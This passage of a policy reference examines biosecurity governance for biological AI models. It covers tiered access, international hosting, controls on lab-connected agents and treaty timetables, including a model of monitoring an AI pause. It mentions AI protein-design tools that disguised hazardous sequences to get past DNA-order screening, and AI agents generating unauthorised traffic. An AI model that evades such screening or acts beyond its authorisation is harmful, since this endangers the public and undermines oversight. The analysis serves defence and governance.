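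The legitimacy checks are cumulative. At level 2, the host checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation. When users must give a reason, the host also confirms their identity, for example by video call, and looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, it also examines funding documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers often go further for risky orders and ask for a biosafety officer's signature, which is reasonable because they ship physical material.

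Carter and Butchello also want the hosting service to publish its criteria and apply them consistently, keep tools up to date and easy to compare, and give full access to the code, data and weights when peer review requires it. The service would also set the cybersecurity rules and the licences, which at levels 3 and 4 should forbid passing a model on.

A model's level can rise after its release. When the Arc Institute published Evo 2 in February 2025, it resembled the level 2 example. Seven months later, researchers reported that they had made working bacteriophages from designs by Evo models. Laboratory validation of this kind can help justify a higher level. If a model were available only through an API, its host could have tightened access that week. Governments should therefore be cautious about letting people download broad models that look harmless only because nobody has tested them.

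Hosting would also give time to prepare before a model is released. Trump and colleagues want the embargo on a worrying model to begin with a written record of the capability testers found, the evidence needed for release, and who will decide. The embargo would end when specified work was finished, such as updating DNA screening or checking that diagnostic tests still worked. Their precedent is from cybersecurity, where about 50 selected partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws before any general release. They would start with small pilots, because waiting for a perfect treaty would leave each decision to companies.

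OpenAI reserves GPT-Rosalind for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them, decides who meets them and can change them. An international host could decide independently who gets access and give applicants a right of appeal.

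### Agents that can use a laboratory

Cloud laboratories are automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, says they pair robots with AI agents that help customers, and warns that this business model strains export controls. Copying an open agent's software doesn't give a user the laboratory's robots, reagents or permits. Controls on access to the laboratory would therefore work even against a user whose design came from a model that spread years ago.

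Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, think an agent's ability to act matters as much as its knowledge. An agent that only reads papers may need only ordinary guidance, while one that can order DNA or send jobs to a cloud laboratory may need formal controls. Luhachack and colleagues suggest restricted permissions, human approval before any outside action, logs that reveal tampering, and a list of permitted procedures. A biological model cannot provide these safeguards itself because it cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains.

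Cloud lab operators would have to do most of this. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, recommends that they screen requests and check customers as DNA suppliers do, under common standards so that a rejected customer can't switch to another firm. An international host could supply those standards and refuse to connect its own models to laboratories that ignored them. The main gap is that a skilled person with a private laboratory doesn't need a cloud lab.

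### Testing models that are already public

Copies of released models are already widespread, so a host could add only knowledge about them, though that would still be useful. Aveggio and colleagues point out that developers and governments have no reliable way to compare what biological tools can do, and that laboratory tests are too expensive for many groups. A host could fine-tune the most widely used open models as a capable user might, test them, and warn the people who run defences about what it finds.

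This has already worked in one case. Researchers found that AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous sequences well enough to get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. According to Trump and colleagues, evaluators with early warning and a good way to test the software were able to strengthen it. Microsoft then worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an international body outside government, to put the study's hazardous data and tools under tiered access without a treaty.

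Test results can be hazardous too, because a public ranking of the models best at altering viruses would help people who intend harm choose one. Aveggio and colleagues propose publishing general performance scores and restricting the sensitive results to vetted developers, researchers and security officials. A host that already checked its users could do this with little extra work.

### Who would pay, and who would be slowed down

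Universities build many of these models, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, argues that they are unlikely to adopt managed access. Promotion committees took years to persuade to reward open code and open weights, and few would give the same credit for a restricted release. A hosted service also costs money for as long as it runs, and a laboratory's grant eventually ends.

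Carter and Butchello propose that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules, and pay for shared platforms and standard licences. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure data platform, with user fees covering later costs. An international host could remove most of the expense in the same way. Credit is a harder problem, because many journals and funders require scientists to publish their data and tools. Journals could accept deposit with a host instead, and the host could tell developers how many scientists used their model, a figure that promotion committees might come to respect.

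Controlling access to data also burdens the people who would use it. NIH committees that review requests for human genetic data can take months to consider one, and scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary. The virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions*, who would be among those affected, were sceptical about both the near-term benefits and risks of biological AI tools, though many expected their views to change.

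Bloomfield and colleagues respond with narrow definitions, guaranteed deadlines and appeals. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "legitimate researchers should have access", but that nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced. *Know your scientist* compares the checks to those banks make on customers, and estimates that a single application through a scientist's own institution would add little to the approvals laboratories already need. That estimate seems fair for a well-run university but is less convincing for a small company that has to find a sponsor.

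An outbreak would be the hardest test of the rules. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and that companies were using early data to design vaccines before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how the virus attached to human cells might well have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide whether to do so before anyone knew how serious the virus was.

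One remedy would be to approve vaccine developers and public health laboratories in advance, so that they could use restricted data from the first day. If the restrictions were lifted altogether instead, nobody could reimpose them on data that people had already downloaded.

### What could wait for a treaty

Delay does permanent harm only where somebody can make a copy in the meantime.

| Target | Do uncontrolled copies exist? | What a host would add | Could control wait for a treaty? |
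|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights and public sequences | Yes | Tests and warnings | No treaty could recover them |
| New BDL-3 and BDL-4 data | No | Secure use across borders, common grading | No |
| Private datasets | Few | Custody if the owner closes or sells, independent testing | Usually, while the owner keeps them private |
| Future high-risk models | No | Custody and testing before release | No |
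| Agents linked to laboratories | Of some agents, but not of the laboratories | Common rules for permissions and customers | For a while |

Controls on cloud laboratories can wait longest, because an operator can start checking customers at any time and the checks will cover every later order. Someone might still misuse a laboratory before then, so waiting isn't safe. Rules on new data and future weights are more urgent, because they will never apply to files that a laboratory publishes before the rules take effect.

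Funders and developers can impose the urgent controls now, without a treaty. A treaty would matter later, when governments wanted assurance about laboratories abroad.

If governments could start with only one of these controls, restricting access to the top two levels of new pathogen data would probably be the best choice. Relatively few laboratories produce such data. Most of them are apparently in one country, and many depend on public grants. Unlike custody of future models, withholding the data would also limit what people could do with models they have already downloaded.

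## A worked comparison of the timetables

An international host would be in time for a dangerous capability if it opened before people outside any control could obtain that capability. The condition is

*N* ≤ *L* + *W*

where *N* is the negotiating time, *L* is how long before the capability first appears the talks begin, and *W* is the diffusion window, all in months. This is this reference's own arithmetic. It simplifies the earlier comparison of dates by counting from the day governments agree to negotiate. If talks began 18 months before a capability appeared, and its developer kept it restricted for six months, governments would have 24 months to open the host. *L* can also be negative. Talks that began three months after the capability appeared would already have lost three months of the diffusion window.

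### How early the talks would have to start

The table shows the smallest *L* that would work, which is *N* minus *W*. The six-month window is the time other researchers took to match AlphaFold 3. The 48-month window is an assumption about how long a capability built on private data might stay restricted.

| Timetable | *N* | *L* needed if *W* is 6 | *L* needed if *W* is 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya Protocol, mandate to entry into force | 128 | 122 | 80 |
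| PABS annex, if ratification takes as long as Nagoya's | 68 | 62 | 20 |
| PABS annex, mandate to adoption only | 24 or more | 18 or more | −24 or more |
| Fast case | about 6 | about 0 | about −42 |

**Nagoya.** At this pace, talks would have to start about ten years before the appearance of a capability that spread as quickly as AlphaFold 3's. If governments agreed a mandate in December 2026, the host would open in August 2037, in time only for capabilities that first appeared in February 2037 or later. With the longer window, the earliest such date would be August 2033. These dates are optimistic because governments would first need time to agree on a mandate, which took 17 months for Nagoya. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* lists a planning meeting in March 2003 and a working group session that December, which drafted terms of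 reference for the talks, a stage that hosting has not reached.

With ratification, the annex would take 68 months, from the May 2025 mandate to January 2031, assuming that governments adopt it in May 2027. A hosting treaty on this timetable would need a head start of about five years for a capability that spread quickly, but less than two years for one protected by private data.

The row that counts the annex only to adoption gives 24 months, which is a minimum. *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (Africa Global Village, 2026) reports that when countries asked for more time in the spring of 2026, they left open the option of finishing at a special session of the Assembly that year. They still had no agreed text in mid-November. Adoption would not open a host either. The row is realistic only for a treaty that took effect after a few signatures, as the convention on early notification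 of nuclear accidents did, and whose host was ready to open when the treaty was signed.

**The fast case.** Agreement takes six months, roughly as long as WHO needed to arrange the BioHub and governments needed for the early-notification convention after Chernobyl. Governments could then wait until the capability appeared before negotiating, provided they noticed it at once, but they might not. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If governments were similarly slow to recognise a biological model's capability, the host would open in month eight, two months after the window had closed.

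If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, *W* is zero and *L* must be at least as long as *N*. Even in the fast case, talks must then start six months before anyone has the capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that work may have to begin years before a challenge arises because of such lags.

Negotiators could shorten *N* by agreeing on the main duties first and the details later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on general AI, leaves many technical details to annexes that governments would finish afterwards. It cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the specifics of inspection with the IAEA. This approach would save time only if the hosting treaty could take effect before its annexes were finished, which the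 Pandemic Agreement cannot do.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats hosting as either in place or absent, but interim arrangements could protect some models before a treaty took effect. If a funder or a voluntary host kept a model restricted for an extra year, *W* would be 12 months longer and the talks could start 12 months later. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older methods of control, from referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all of them began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for others. For example, the New York clearing house examined its member banks, and expelled those that failed, before the United States had a central bank and before the law took over the task. A list like this probably leaves out many first steps that were never developed further. Interim rules can also be too weak to affect *W*, as the voluntary Bonn Guidelines were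 for access and benefit-sharing.

A smaller group of states could reach agreement sooner, but *W* depends on the least careful holder of the capability anywhere. Suppose five countries take 12 months to open a host, but a laboratory in a sixth country publishes an equivalent model in month nine. The host would then be too late for that capability. Partial membership therefore works best for capabilities that outsiders cannot soon reproduce.

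*L* can't be known in advance, because nobody knows when the capability will appear, but governments could still compare the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that talks begin today and the first dangerous capability is equally likely to appear in any month of the next ten years. With a six-month diffusion window, the host would have no chance of being in time on Nagoya's timetable, about a 48% chance if *N* were 68 months, and an 85% chance if *N* were 24 months. Shortening the talks by a year would add ten percentage points. The real odds are unknown, but the example shows why a government that is unsure of the date still has reason to hurry.

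Governments also don't know which capability to prepare for. A small virology tool and a general-purpose model would each have its own *L* and *W*, and the host would have to choose which computers, testers and security to pay for before anyone knew which of the two would become dangerous first.

Negotiating a treaty could itself shorten the diffusion window. Negotiations are public and slow, so a developer who disliked the coming rule could publish a model before it applied. Some scientists might do so because they believe in open research, and some companies might do so to win users while they still could. If talks began on the day a capability appeared, with *N* at 24 months and *W* at 48, governments would appear to have two years to spare, but a single release in month ten would leave them 14 months too late. It is unclear how many developers would act this way. Funders could reduce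 the risk by restricting the relevant releases from the day talks opened.

The calculation also leaves out the quality of the agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the last significant international agreement on outer space lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged. Terms that governments accepted in six months to meet a deadline might last as long, which is a reason to include reviews in the agreement.

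### An agreement with a clock

The comparison so far rests on the assumption that a host that opens in time stays useful. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how an agreement can start well and then fail, although the paper is about a pause in general AI development between two rival powers, not the hosting of biological models.

In the main example, the leading country is six months ahead. Both countries agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each worries that the other will advance in secret. The response window is the time a country has to discover the other's secret progress and resume its own development before it loses its position. For the leader, the window is the time the follower would need to catch up, minus any delay in restarting.

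The follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because its progress slows as it gets closer. In the model, 81% of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas. As the gap narrows, it has fewer ideas left to absorb and must rely on its own slower research.

During the pause, though, both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power from its first day and catches up sooner. This shortens the response window, even though the capability gap has not changed and nobody has broken the rules.

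Whether the agreement survives depends on two tests. Gan gives each outcome an illustrative value to a government:

- 3.2 for advancing without an answer from the other side
- 2.5 for a pause that both sides respect
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances

A cheat who is caught in time gets the race, worth 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of being caught within the window reaches about 32%. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach that chance, which Gan measures in expected findings per month. Both governments must also think the monitoring worth its cost. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each than the race, and monitoring costs 27 for each unit of intensity, so neither will pay for more than about 0.056 findings per month. The two tests can both be met only while

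response window ≥ 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

where 0.383 is the monitoring intensity multiplied by the window that gives a 32% chance of detection.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Do both tests hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
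| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement can hold until month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost so much that both governments would prefer to race. With a two-month delay in restarting, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation is worth more to them and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

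These dates depend heavily on the inputs. Gan says that some of the values assigned to governments are not based on evidence, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The main example fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may fail after 12.4 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that being overtaken is a serious loss even if the leader would later regain first place. Deterrence is also weaker than it may sound, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed about 68% of the time.

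### What carries over to biological hosting

The agreement fails for a reason that also applies to a biological host, although none of Gan's dates do. Outsiders' ability to rebuild a hosted model will probably improve even while the model stays secure, because coding agents get better at reproducing published methods and laboratories measure more viral variants. The host would therefore need to keep estimating how long a competent group would take to build an equivalent. A late start would also be more damaging than the first table suggests. If the window for private data fell from 48 months to 24 before the capability appeared, the head start needed in the 68-month row would rise from 20 months to 44.

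Gan's timetable depends mainly on computing power, whereas data probably matter more for specialised biological models. Gan's comparison gives some support for controlling knowledge as well as hardware. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas lengthens its catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months. In biology, restricting the most sensitive measurements might have a similar effect, though nobody has calibrated a model to estimate its size.

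The response to cheating is harder to apply to a hosting agreement. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a secret programme can restart its own and recover much of its position. No state has a comparable remedy once a laboratory has published the weights of a hazardous AI model. Monitors would have to find the hidden model before publication, and they might have only days to do so.

Matched safety research makes Gan's agreement last longer by raising the value of cooperation, and a host could use access to its models in the same way. A member that broke the rules would lose access, so a better service would give each government more reason to comply and keep paying for inspections.

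Gan also suggests requiring faster detection as a pause goes on. A hosting treaty could set review dates for the same purpose. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year limit and allowed five-year extensions, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Major powers probably wouldn't join a hosting treaty without a similar exit, and negotiators would have to decide whether a departing state could take its models back.
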